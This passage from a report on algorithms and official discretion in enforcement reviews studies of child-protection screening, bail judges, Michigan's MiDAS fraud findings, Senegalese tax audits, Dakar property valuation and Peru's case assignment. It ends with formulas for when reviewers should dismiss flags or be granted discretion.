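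The call workers also may not have noticed that anything was wrong. If they had ignored the tool and relied on the phone call and the family's records, they would still have investigated more of the underrated reports, because the records that made those families look risky also determined the corrected scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues respond that behaviour changed after the tool was launched. The share of reports that call workers investigated stayed at around 45%, but it rose from 58% to 71% among reports with a corrected removal score of 18 or more. This suggests that the tool influenced them, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that the displayed score made almost no difference for these same reports. Something else may have caused part of the rise.

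Investigators' later findings support the call workers' judgement. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case to provide services for more than half of those the tool had underrated, compared with 15% of the others. Investigations also became somewhat more productive after the tool's launch. The share that led to services rose from 18% to 21%, and the share that led neither to services nor to a link with an existing case fell from 63% to 56%.

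After discussing the results with county staff, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two main reasons why call workers could resist bad scores. The workers could open the records themselves, which still showed the correct information even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and nobody knows whether staff who started later would do as well. The tool gave only a number, with no explanation. A list of its inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded call workers that they no longer needed to open the records. The county has since fixed the fault.

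### How 62 bail judges compared with an algorithm

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free or stays in jail until trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city then stopped using its algorithm, at least temporarily, because of the pandemic. Bail suits a study of override quality because the judges have a single legal aim. They must release most defendants while minimising misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

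The algorithm gave points for facts such as age, criminal record and pending charges, and converted the points into risk scores from 1 to 6. It recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new crime. Judges could override its recommendations for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining, for an overall override rate of 18%.

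A judge may override because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the disagreement about risk tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a version of the algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among defendants the judge released − misconduct rate among defendants the algorithm would have released

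The judge and the algorithm release the same number of defendants, so for each defendant she releases against the algorithm's ranking, she also detains one against it. Her discretion reduces misconduct only if the defendants she detains against the ranking are riskier than those she releases in their place.

The algorithm would have released some of the people the judges detained, and nobody can observe whether they would have committed misconduct if released. Boston's researchers faced the same problem with restaurants that inspectors did not visit. Angelova and colleagues got around it by using the way the court assigned cases. Within a given shift and period, cases went to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. If one judge released everyone with a low score, the misconduct rate among those people would be the rate for low-score defendants in general.

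Few judges are that lenient, so the researchers extrapolated. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They did this for a series of score cutoffs. For the 84.5% of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimated misconduct rate is 13.8%. A judge who released 84.5% of her defendants and had a misconduct rate of 16% would be 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

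After adjusting for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. That figure is much less certain, with a margin of error from roughly 42% to 97%, so it is possible that most judges did better than random release.

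The researchers checked whether the judges were pursuing something other than a low overall misconduct rate. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. At least 74% of judges did worse within every group of defendants the researchers examined, by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. The more accurate judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so the weaker judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main findings.

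### What set the better judges apart

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and this was not just luck. A judge who did one percentage point worse than another in the first half of her cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. The better judges overrode about as often as the others and at similar risk scores. The two groups did not differ reliably in experience, politics, race or gender. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

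The two groups also used the facts available to the algorithm in almost the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained one model per group to imitate its release decisions from those facts alone, and the two models performed almost identically. The judges in the better group did better than their model, while the other judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from their use of private information.

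The weaker judges gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address, and too little to warnings in the file that did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, although neither the algorithm nor the report showed what a defendant could afford. The better judges more often imposed supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones attached less importance to a defendant's race and more to mental health, addiction and finances.

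Weaker judges also overreacted to alarming cases. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while free awaiting trial, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, mostly because they released fewer low-risk defendants. Usually another judge had released the arrested person, and the arrest provided almost no information about the next defendants. The better judges' release rates did not measurably change after such cases.

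These comparisons define a better judge generously. Angelova and colleagues included any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of those judges probably did worse than the algorithm too. Conditions were also poor for human judgement. Judges usually decided from a short written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and rarely asked the defendant anything.

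The judges often overrode the algorithm, but it still influenced them. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in borderline cases. Judges can therefore defer too much in some cases and override too much in others, and advising them to trust the software less would correct only the first problem.

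### Michigan's fraud findings

The evidence from Michigan is closer to ordinary enforcement. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment insurance agency used software called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. The software made some findings and imposed the penalties by itself, and referred other cases to an investigator.

The agency later re-examined 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Many accounts give an error rate of 93%. That figure, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

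Case selection may explain some or all of the gap between the 85% and 44% error rates, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random and the ones it referred may have been stronger from the start. If the flags investigators received had also been 85% wrong, they would have had to be about seven times as likely to uphold a right flag as a wrong one to reach 44%, which would be impressive. The 44% is also the share of wrong findings only among cases that investigators upheld. Because the figures omit the cases they dismissed, neither the corrective nor the mistaken override rate can be calculated.

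It is also unclear how thorough the investigators were. The agency's notice *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes these cases as involving agency staff and contact with the claimant. That description would fit an investigator who interviewed the claimant and checked her payslips, but it might also fit one who sent a letter and upheld the finding when no reply came.

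Part of the problem was that investigators used the same faulty method as the software. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the agency's reasons for reversing 6,872 of the first 14,454 findings with staff involvement that it reviewed that year. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, averaging would make it look as if she earned $500 every week, including the weeks when she reported no work. An investigator who applied that method correctly would still have accused her of fraud. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

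In another 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. This suggests that some of the original reviews had failed to collect available evidence. In 5%, the claimant had not been overpaid, so there could be no fraud.

A reversal did not always mean the claimant had done nothing wrong. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. It also concluded that most people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. An alert may therefore correctly identify an overpayment but wrongly attribute it to fraud, an error that a reviewer who checks only the amount will miss.

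Since August 2015, staff have had to make every fraud finding. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million after its review, and the state agreed to a further $20 million settlement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) reported that staff were still designing a replacement for MiDAS in December 2023.

### Do overseers correct discriminatory advice?

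Reviewers may also fail to correct software because they share its preferences, or because they have preferences of their own. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

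About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a separate grade for each characteristic, so a participant could see that the AI had marked an applicant down for being a woman.

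Despite this, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. The rate was 55% for both, according to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues. Choosing between two applicants at random would mean agreeing with the AI half the time, so participants showed little deference to either AI. If we treat the generic AI's advice as wrong and the fair AI's as right, the corrective and mistaken override rates were both 45%, the same pattern as in office B. This method is crude because the generic AI must often have recommended the same applicant as the fair one would have.

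Human oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced bias by gender, but not by nationality, perhaps because participants cared more about nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians Italian ones. Their choices reflected these preferences as much with an AI as without one. An earlier official summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024) also describes participants as largely ignoring the advice and following their own discriminatory preferences.

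Gaudeul and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which people relied on AI selectively, depending on whether it supported what they already believed. This tendency, called selective adherence, differs from automation bias because people follow the advice only when they agree with it. The American immigration officers described earlier, who seldom objected to high risk ratings, may have behaved similarly.

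The experiment also gave participants a reason to accept discrimination. The generic AI predicted applicants' performance with about 92% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair one, and participants earned more if they chose better performers. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Enforcement officials might do better, because they do not earn a commission on the people they select and the law often forbids them to discriminate. However, a target for the number of violations found could create similar pressure.

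### Why people catch some errors and add others

The results of the hotline and bail studies seem to conflict on whether people improve on software because the comparisons were different. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined how call workers responded to a tool that had malfunctioned, while Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that worked as intended. Call workers could resist every faulty score and still predict less accurately than the corrected tool, a possibility De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test. Reviewers may therefore protect against a broken system but add errors to one that works.

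The kind of mistake also matters, because reviewers can check for only some kinds. A call worker who sees a low score can open the family's file and find the history that the tool missed, but a judge can't look up whether a defendant will come back to court next month. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly studied tasks where people could in principle find the answer, such as medical diagnosis. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard software after seeing it make mistakes. Researchers have mostly studied it in forecasting, where even the best method will often be wrong and so gives people many reasons to abandon it.

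Enforcement involves both checking records and making forecasts. A reviewer should be able to catch a mistaken flag about whether a taxpayer's wages match her employer's report, because the answer is on record. In Boston, inspectors had to forecast whether they would find violations at a particular restaurant on an upcoming visit, and their overrides did not improve the results.

The settings also differed in what reviewers knew that the software did not. The hotline staff heard the phone call, while the tool used only administrative records. The judges' reports contained some extra facts, but only a minority of judges used them well. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only the characteristics that the generic AI saw, so they had little to contribute except their own preferences. Michigan's investigators could contact claimants, but their agency's method for calculating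 wages was wrong, so applying it more carefully would not have helped.

Other differences are harder to assess. Call workers needed approval to drop a report that the tool had marked as mandatory, which may have discouraged careless overrides, while judges needed no approval to override. The call workers had also worked without a score until 2016, whereas the bail court had used risk scores since the mid-2000s. No study has varied these conditions one at a time in a working agency, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

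Reviewers also differ widely around the average, and an agency cannot identify its best ones by counting their overrides. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018, cited by Angelova and colleagues) found that hiring managers who more often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. But among the bail judges, frequent overriders were not reliably better or worse than the rest. Even with about 600 cases per judge on average, the estimates were too imprecise to say with confidence how well each judge performed.

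## Do officials or algorithms choose better enforcement targets?

Officials who override software are correcting a list it has already produced. A fuller test of their judgement is to let officials and an algorithm choose cases separately and compare what the inspections find. Algorithms did better than Boston's restaurant inspectors and most of the bail judges studied, but in Senegal tax inspectors did better than the algorithm.

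### Senegal's tax audits

Each year Senegal's tax administration draws up a programme of firms to audit. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which inspectors picked half of the programme and a transparent risk-scoring formula picked the other half. The study's records cover the programmes for 2018 to 2020.

A team of inspectors carries out each full audit, and a single inspector carries out each short audit, according to the trial's AEA RCT Registry entry, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*. Inspectors and the algorithm each picked half of the firms for full audits. For short audits, inspectors picked 45% of the firms, the algorithm picked 45%, and the researchers drew the remaining 10% at random, according to an early version of the paper, *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021).

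The audits the algorithm selected were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those officials selected, and they detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The gap in detected evasion may partly reflect audits that inspectors never carried out. Inspectors might, for example, have completed 60 of every 100 audits they chose themselves and 43 of every 100 the algorithm chose. At those completion rates, the algorithm's list would yield 28% less even if every completed audit found the same amount. If the 47% gap counts missing audits as finding nothing, completed audits from the algorithm's list would have found about 26% less on average than those from the inspectors' list. The algorithm would then have picked worse firms, but about half of its shortfall would come from inspectors not auditing the firms it picked.

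It is unclear why inspectors left more of the algorithm's audits undone. In a 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer reported that differences in the firms' recorded characteristics could not explain the gap. Inspectors may have known things that were not on record, such as that a firm had stopped trading, or they may have cared less about cases they had not chosen. The International Growth Centre (IGC), which researches economic growth in developing countries, calls implementation the main bottleneck in Senegal. It also reports that firms rated the algorithm's audits less positively.

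Brockmeyer's abstract described the algorithm's audits as faster and less demanding of staff. This is consistent with the later finding that these audits were less cost-effective, because an audit that finds 47% less evasion must cost 47% less to be equally cost-effective.

The researchers planned to measure corruption by asking firms about bribes, gifts and attempts at collusion. Firms may not answer honestly, so slides from EDI (2018), the research programme that published the early versions of the paper, suggested a list experiment. Some firms see a list of harmless statements, and others see the same list plus a statement about paying bribes. Each firm reports only how many statements are true, so no firm has to admit to bribery, but the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of firms that paid a bribe.

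The algorithm changed only how the administration chose firms, so its failure to reduce corruption is not surprising. Officials still carried out the audits, and an inspector can ask for a bribe no matter who selected the firm.

### Which figures are current

Two versions of the results are in circulation, and both bear the year 2025.

| Version | Algorithm's audits carried out | Evasion they detected |
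|---|---|---|
| Brockmeyer's 2024 abstract | Less likely than inspectors' picks | A similar amount |
| Original abstract of the 2025 paper | 18 percentage points less likely | 89% less |
| Revised abstract | 17 percentage points less likely | 47% less |

The original figures still appear in one listing of the World Bank paper by Bachas and colleagues and in the version issued by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists. The revised figures appear in the World Bank's January 2026 archive of the paper's data and code, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026).

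For every 100 francs of evasion that inspectors' picks uncovered, the algorithm's picks uncovered 11 in the original figures and 53 in the revised ones. Bachas and colleagues do not explain the change in their abstract. In a review also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the calculations for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper, but they do not explain why the published results differ from the earlier ones.

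A few very large cases could account for swings like this, since they can dominate the total in any set of audits. The amounts also depend partly on firm size, because inspectors tended to pick firms with larger revenues, according to the 2022 version, *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022). Both explanations are guesses. The finding that inspectors were more likely to carry out audits they had picked themselves has stayed the same since 2024, but the size of their advantage in detected evasion is much less certain.

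### Would a better algorithm have won?

The researchers based the Senegal formula on international best practice rather than training it on known evaders, because the tax administration had no reliable data on which firms evaded tax. The experiment therefore does not show whether a more sophisticated algorithm would have done better than the inspectors.

Bachas and colleagues later tested machine learning and concluded that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They used a random forest, the same kind of model as Boston's richer algorithm, according to the guide to their code, *README* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025). They think the results reflect the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

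The researchers had tax declarations, customs records, government payments to firms and sales reported by other businesses. These records can expose a firm that imports far more than it declares, but not a shop that underreports its cash sales. An inspector who has seen how busy the shop is may have a better idea of its sales.

The test is limited because the random forest could learn only from audits that took place. It could not learn to find a kind of evader that neither the inspectors nor the formula had ever picked. The test also could not show whether inspectors would have carried out the audits that the random forest suggested.

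Results from Italy are more favourable to machine learning. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues) uses tax returns and audits for the country's whole population of sole proprietors. It estimates that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with the same number chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. Officials would still choose the other 90%, so the result supports replacing their worst choices but not ending their discretion. The estimate is based on past audits, and the gain would be smaller if Italian officials failed to carry out the new audits as often as Senegalese inspectors did.

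American tax officials have even better data because they conduct random audits. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used such audits from 2010 to 2014 and found that results depend heavily on what the model is set to predict. A model can estimate either how likely someone is to have underreported income or how much. Suppose one filer has a 90% chance of hiding $500 and another has a 30% chance of hiding $50,000. A model that predicts likelihood would rank the first filer higher. A model that predicts the amount would rank the second higher, because the expected underreporting is $15,000 compared with $450. An inspector would probably see at once that the second case was worth more, but a model would rank it higher only if its designers had chosen to predict the amount.

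The target must also be something the agency can act on. The IGC describes research in an Indian state where machine learning accurately identified ghost firms, which exist only on paper. This did not necessarily lead to more enforcement, because the models were trained on proxies for fraud that did not always match violations the authorities could pursue.

### Property values in Dakar

The Senegalese tax administration also took part in an experiment in which an algorithm did better than officials. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied property tax in the capital, Dakar, in *Discretion versus algorithms*, a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies. The tax depends on the annual rent a property earns or could earn, but most rental agreements are informal and few sales are officially recorded. Field officials therefore estimated the rent using their own judgement.

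During a property census from June 2021 to April 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 94 small neighbourhoods, with over 41,600 properties, to two valuation methods. In half of them, officials used their own judgement. In the other half, an algorithm calculated each value from satellite images and the features that officials had recorded on site. The researchers later applied another algorithm, the "pure rule", to the same neighbourhoods. It used only a property's location and built area, and no information from officials.

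To find out which method was most accurate, Knebelmann and colleagues had certified property assessors value 2,289 of the properties. They then measured the error in each official value:

error = |value on the tax roll − assessor's value|

The algorithm that used officials' notes reduced this error by 45% compared with officials' judgement. The pure rule, which left out the notes, reduced it by 56%, although it had fitted the data used to build it less well. It did better because the notes contained mistakes about the properties.

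The algorithms also made the tax fairer between rich and poor owners. The table shows tax as a share of annual rental value.

| Method | Cheapest fifth of properties | Most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| What the law implies | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Officials' judgement | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Algorithm with officials' notes | Not compared here | 5.2% |
| Pure rule | Not compared here | 6.6% |

The owner of an expensive building that could earn 10 million francs a year should pay 860,000 francs. The bill would be 170,000 francs at the officials' average and 660,000 under the pure rule. Owners of similar properties also received very different bills under the officials' method. Differences between the officials who did the valuations accounted for 34% of the variation in error.

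Officials who undervalue expensive buildings might be taking bribes, so Knebelmann and colleagues asked them to estimate the value of properties from photographs. Officials had nothing to gain in this exercise, yet they undervalued expensive properties just as they did in the field. Meeting the owner also made little difference to their valuations in the field. The researchers conclude that officials lacked knowledge and were not colluding with owners. Officials were also biased, valuing the same photographed property 31% lower when told that the owner was retired.

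Officials still did better than the algorithm on the cheapest properties, which they were less likely to overvalue. They did relatively better there if they had met the owner or the property was rented, which suggests they had picked up useful local information. If the government especially wants to avoid overcharging these owners, Knebelmann and colleagues recommend leaving the cheapest fifth of properties to officials and using the pure rule for the rest.

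The method of valuation had no significant effect on taxpayers' stated willingness to pay hypothetical bills. They slightly preferred the algorithm after learning that it made the tax more equitable. Stated willingness is weaker evidence than payment, but the ratio of tax paid to the cost of valuing properties also rose, from 8.5 under the officials' method to 35 under the pure rule.

The main doubt is whether the assessors valued properties accurately, because Knebelmann and colleagues used those valuations both to build the algorithms and to judge them. If the assessors had made systematic errors, the algorithms would have copied those errors and still appeared accurate. The researchers tested the algorithms on properties that were not used to build them, and also rebuilt the algorithms with property values from their own surveys. The rebuilt versions predicted less well but still outperformed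 the officials.

### Why evasion is harder to predict than rent

An assessor can value any building in Dakar, so the researchers could collect 4,916 valuations and fit the algorithms to them. Collecting a similar sample of tax evaders would require audits, which are expensive and may miss what the evaders hide. Knebelmann and colleagues give this as one reason their results differ from those of the audit experiment.

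They also point out that the officials who picked firms for audit were highly skilled, while the field officials in Dakar had less training and lower pay than the assessors. Differences in expertise may therefore explain part of the contrast, whatever the task. According to Knebelmann and colleagues, more training would not have closed much of the gap in Dakar.

Two other differences probably mattered. First, a building's size and location are visible from above and hard for the owner to change to lower the bill, whereas a firm that learns what raises its risk score can adjust its tax return. Second, the algorithm in Dakar produced the property value itself, and another government body sent out the bills. In the audit programme, the algorithm's output was only the start of a long audit that inspectors could leave undone.

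Most enforcement alerts are more like the audits. A hazardous-waste inspectorate or a securities regulator looks for conduct that people have reason to hide, and learns the truth only in the cases it investigates. But some enforcement work is more like the valuations. For example, if an agency can measure a chimney's emissions continuously, it can calculate whether they exceed the limit without having to judge where to look.

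### Polluters in Gujarat and case files in Peru

Pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat offer a closer comparison. Duflo and colleagues (2018) compared inspections assigned at random with those the regulator chose. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) cites that study and the Senegalese audits as evidence that removing discretion can make enforcement worse when officials know things that are missing from the data.

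The regulator's discretion is most valuable when a few plants cause much of the harm. Suppose 5 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator can inspect 20. Random inspections would reach one of the five on average. A regulator that suspects the right plants, because of complaints or a bad smell on an earlier visit, might reach four.

Choosing better targets than a random draw shows that the regulator knows something, but not that it knows more than an algorithm would, because a risk score based on past violations could do the same. Senegal's inspectors met a harder standard by outperforming a risk score, though the score was not particularly strong.

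Ferreira and Cermeño León studied a later stage of enforcement, in which analysts at OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, turn inspection reports into charges and penalties. Once the agency notifies a firm of the charges, it has nine months to decide the case and can extend this once by three months. After that it must close the case, so a firm can escape a penalty only because the analyst is slow.

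In 2023 OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, randomly assigned some analysts to receive their cases from managers, as before, and others to receive them from an algorithm. The algorithm was designed to maximize the number of cases finished, based on each case's complexity and urgency and each analyst's available time. The study covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. Analysts who received cases from managers finished about 40% of them on time, and the rate was about 5 percentage points lower for those who received cases from the algorithm. Fines and appeals were similar in both groups, so the algorithm group's slower work was not more careful.

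Ferreira and Cermeño León found that managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, but the algorithm's assignments did not follow this pattern. Managers knew from daily contact who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure, while OEFA had no data on either. OEFA had also run the algorithm before hiring 34 of the analysts, so it could not have taken their strengths into account.

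The algorithm also spread work more evenly between analysts, which may have caused some of the loss by giving slower analysts as much work as faster ones. OEFA got better results from a milder intervention, which was to show analysts a suggested completion date for randomly chosen cases. This raised on-time completion by about 4 percentage points, and most of the gain came from cases that managers had assigned.

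The Peruvian managers decided who should handle a case, not whether a firm deserved investigation. Their advantage is evidence that supervisors know their staff, but it provides little evidence of how well they can spot a polluter.

### Officials who choose with a score in front of them

An agency can use both officials and an algorithm. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested what happens when child protection workers can see a risk score but still make the decision. The trial took place in a county agency, apparently in Colorado, since the researchers used hospital records from that state. About 170 workers met in teams of around six to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

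For a random selection of reported families, teams could open a tool that scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of removal to foster care. The tool used only past records that workers could already look up. Workers didn't have to use it, but they did in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by the children's later hospital records, which agency staff did not write. When teams had access to the tool, injury-related hospitalisations fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%, from roughly 21% to 15%. A broader index of harm, which included abuse and neglect recorded by doctors, fell by 0.06 standard deviations, and the tool also helped workers protect children from the most severe harm. The agency did not investigate more families overall, so the improvement must have come largely from better choices about which families to investigate.

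Without the tool, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than others, and access to the tool halved these gaps. Workers had also been investigating Black children more often than other children with similar risk factors. With the tool, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and Grimon and Mills detected no resulting increase in harm.

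Workers did not achieve this by following the score, since they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the tool changed what they paid attention to, because they wrote more about new elements in the call, all the children in the family and which adult had custody. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation.

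This may help explain why the score changed so few decisions in Douglas County, where teams saw it too late for it to direct their attention. Showing the score last protects reviewers from anchoring, but if this explanation is right, it may also stop them from using the score to decide what to examine.

Grimon and Mills estimated the best results the algorithm could have achieved by deciding alone, but did not test this directly. Workers with the tool did at least as well at preventing harm, though the estimate is imprecise. They did better on equity, because the algorithm alone would have created disparities in investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. Requiring an investigation of every child above a certain score would probably not have helped either, because workers were good at identifying high-scoring children who were at little risk, the equivalent of dismissing mistaken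 flags in enforcement.

Like the hotline staff in Allegheny County, they knew details of the call that the tool did not use. Many enforcement reviewers lack such extra information. A tax flag, for example, may come with only the data that produced it.

Other evidence from child protection is less encouraging. *Routinized Deference* (2025) compared American agencies before and after they adopted screening algorithms, using national data from 2010 to 2023. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, and the share in which investigators confirmed abuse or neglect fell substantially. The paper attributes this to workers under time pressure, who defer to the algorithm and stop analysing cases. However, agencies did not adopt the tools at random, and confirmation rates depend on investigators' standards and on which families they visit. The hospital results are stronger evidence, but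 they come from one county whose workers had helped to design the tool.

### When discretion adds value

These studies differ in country, staff and software, so comparing them can suggest when discretion helps but can rarely prove it. The table separates what the researchers tested from what is still conjecture.

| Possible condition | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion helps more where data are poor | Machine learning promised moderate gains in Senegal and larger ones in Italy | Conjecture; the countries differ in much besides their data |
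| Discretion helps where officials have private information | Peru's managers matched hard cases to experienced analysts; Dakar's officials did better on cheap homes after meeting the owner | Tested for those tasks, but not separately for choosing whom to inspect |
| Discretion suits the search for hidden conduct, and algorithms suit measurement | Inspectors won on tax audits and the algorithms won on property values | Conjecture; the officials' skills and the quality of the algorithms also differed |
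| Discretion is worth less where corruption is common | Algorithmic selection did not reduce corruption in Senegal's audits, and collusion did not explain the errors in Dakar | Both findings tested; the general claim is not |
| Discretion over selection helps when the same officials carry out the inspection | Inspectors in Senegal completed more of the audits they had chosen | Conjecture; no trial varied who did the inspecting |

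The Boston results are a reason to doubt that algorithms suit measurement and officials suit searching. Boston's inspectors were also looking for violations that owners would rather hide, and they did worse than a simple average of past results. The city had records of earlier inspections for many restaurants, while Senegal had little reliable information on evasion, so data quality may matter more than whether the conduct is hidden.

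Corruption is difficult to separate from private information, and *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a theoretical paper from the business school INSEAD, treats the two as a bundle. An official may learn something from a conversation that no database contains, but because nobody else can verify it, she can also invent it. An inspector who says that a firm "looked fine" may have used her experience or taken a bribe. Letting an algorithm decide removes both possibilities, so an agency has to judge whether the information is worth the risk of corruption. Senegal's audits suggest that it can be, at least where inspectors would still have other opportunities for corruption if an algorithm chose the targets.

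The effect of letting officials inspect the cases they choose is perhaps the most important of these conditions to test. Officials may work harder on their own choices because they believe in them, or avoid the algorithm's choices because they resent being told what to do. In Boston, inspectors visited fewer of the restaurants an algorithm had picked, even though they did not know which ones those were. Resentment of software therefore cannot explain the difference, though a preference for familiar targets can. An agency with the same problem would gain little from a more accurate algorithm until it got officials to carry out the inspections it recommended.

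## How much discretion should a supervisor have, and in which direction?

Officials chose better targets than an algorithm in Senegal and worse ones in Boston, so neither is always more accurate. To decide how much discretion to allow, an agency has to consider how much harm each kind of mistake does and who is usually right when officials and the software disagree.

### When a reviewer should dismiss a flag

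Let q be the chance that a flagged case is a real violation, given everything the reviewer knows. This includes the score and anything she has found since, such as the caterer's receipt for the van. Let W be the cost of wrongly pursuing someone, and M the cost of missing a violation. Dismissing the case has an expected cost of q × M, and pursuing it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × W. Dismissal is therefore the better choice when

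q × M < (1 − q) × W, or equivalently q < W / (W + M)

If wrongly pursuing someone is three times as bad as missing a violation, the reviewer should pursue a case only when it is more than 75% likely to be a violation, so she should drop one that is 70% likely. If missing a violation is three times as bad as wrongly pursuing someone, the cut-off falls to 25%, and she should pursue a case that is only 30% likely to be a violation.

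The cut-off depends only on the ratio between the two costs, so an agency doesn't have to express either in money. Someone still has to choose the ratio, and if the agency leaves that to its reviewers, two of them can agree completely about the evidence and still treat the same taxpayer differently.

In the earlier tax example, 13.9% of flags were right. With a cut-off of 0.25, the reviewer should drop an average flag unless she finds something that makes a violation more likely. Of the flags she escalated after scrutiny, 42.1% were right, which is above a cut-off of 0.25 but below one of 0.75.

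The formula leaves out the cost of staff time. If pursuing a case costs an extra amount c whether or not the person broke the law, the cut-off rises to (W + c) / (W + M). With W = 1, M = 3 and c = 0.5, the cut-off rises from 0.25 to 0.375. For an agency with few inspectors, c is high because each audit displaces another.

### When to grant discretion over a class of cases

Reviewers can misjudge q, so the formula does not show whether an agency should trust them to apply it. The agency should grant them discretion over a class of cases if, when they disagree with the software, following the reviewers gives better results on average than following the software. When they agree, the outcome is the same either way.

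Suppose officials want to dismiss some flagged cases, and a share p of these are real violations. The average loss per case is p × M if the officials are followed and (1 − p) × W if the software is followed. The officials should therefore have the final say if p is below W / (W + M), the same cut-off as before. The test is reversed for upward overrides, so officials should be free to pursue unflagged cases if the share of real violations among those they choose is above the cut-off.

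Office A in the earlier comparison dismissed 100 flags, 10 of which were real violations, so p was 10%. It passes easily if missing a violation is three times as bad as a wrongful pursuit, but narrowly fails if missing one is ten times as bad, because the cut-off is then 9.1%. Office B dismissed flags at random, and 80% of the flags it dismissed were real violations, so it fails even with a cut-off of 75%.

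The test can justify discretion in one direction but not the other. If missing a violation is nine times as bad as wrongly pursuing a case, officials should pursue cases where the probability of a violation is above 0.1. Officials who drop flagged cases must then be right more than nine times in ten, while those who pursue unflagged cases need to be right only slightly more than once in ten. If wrongful pursuit does more harm than a missed violation, officials should have more freedom to dismiss flagged cases than to escalate unflagged ones.

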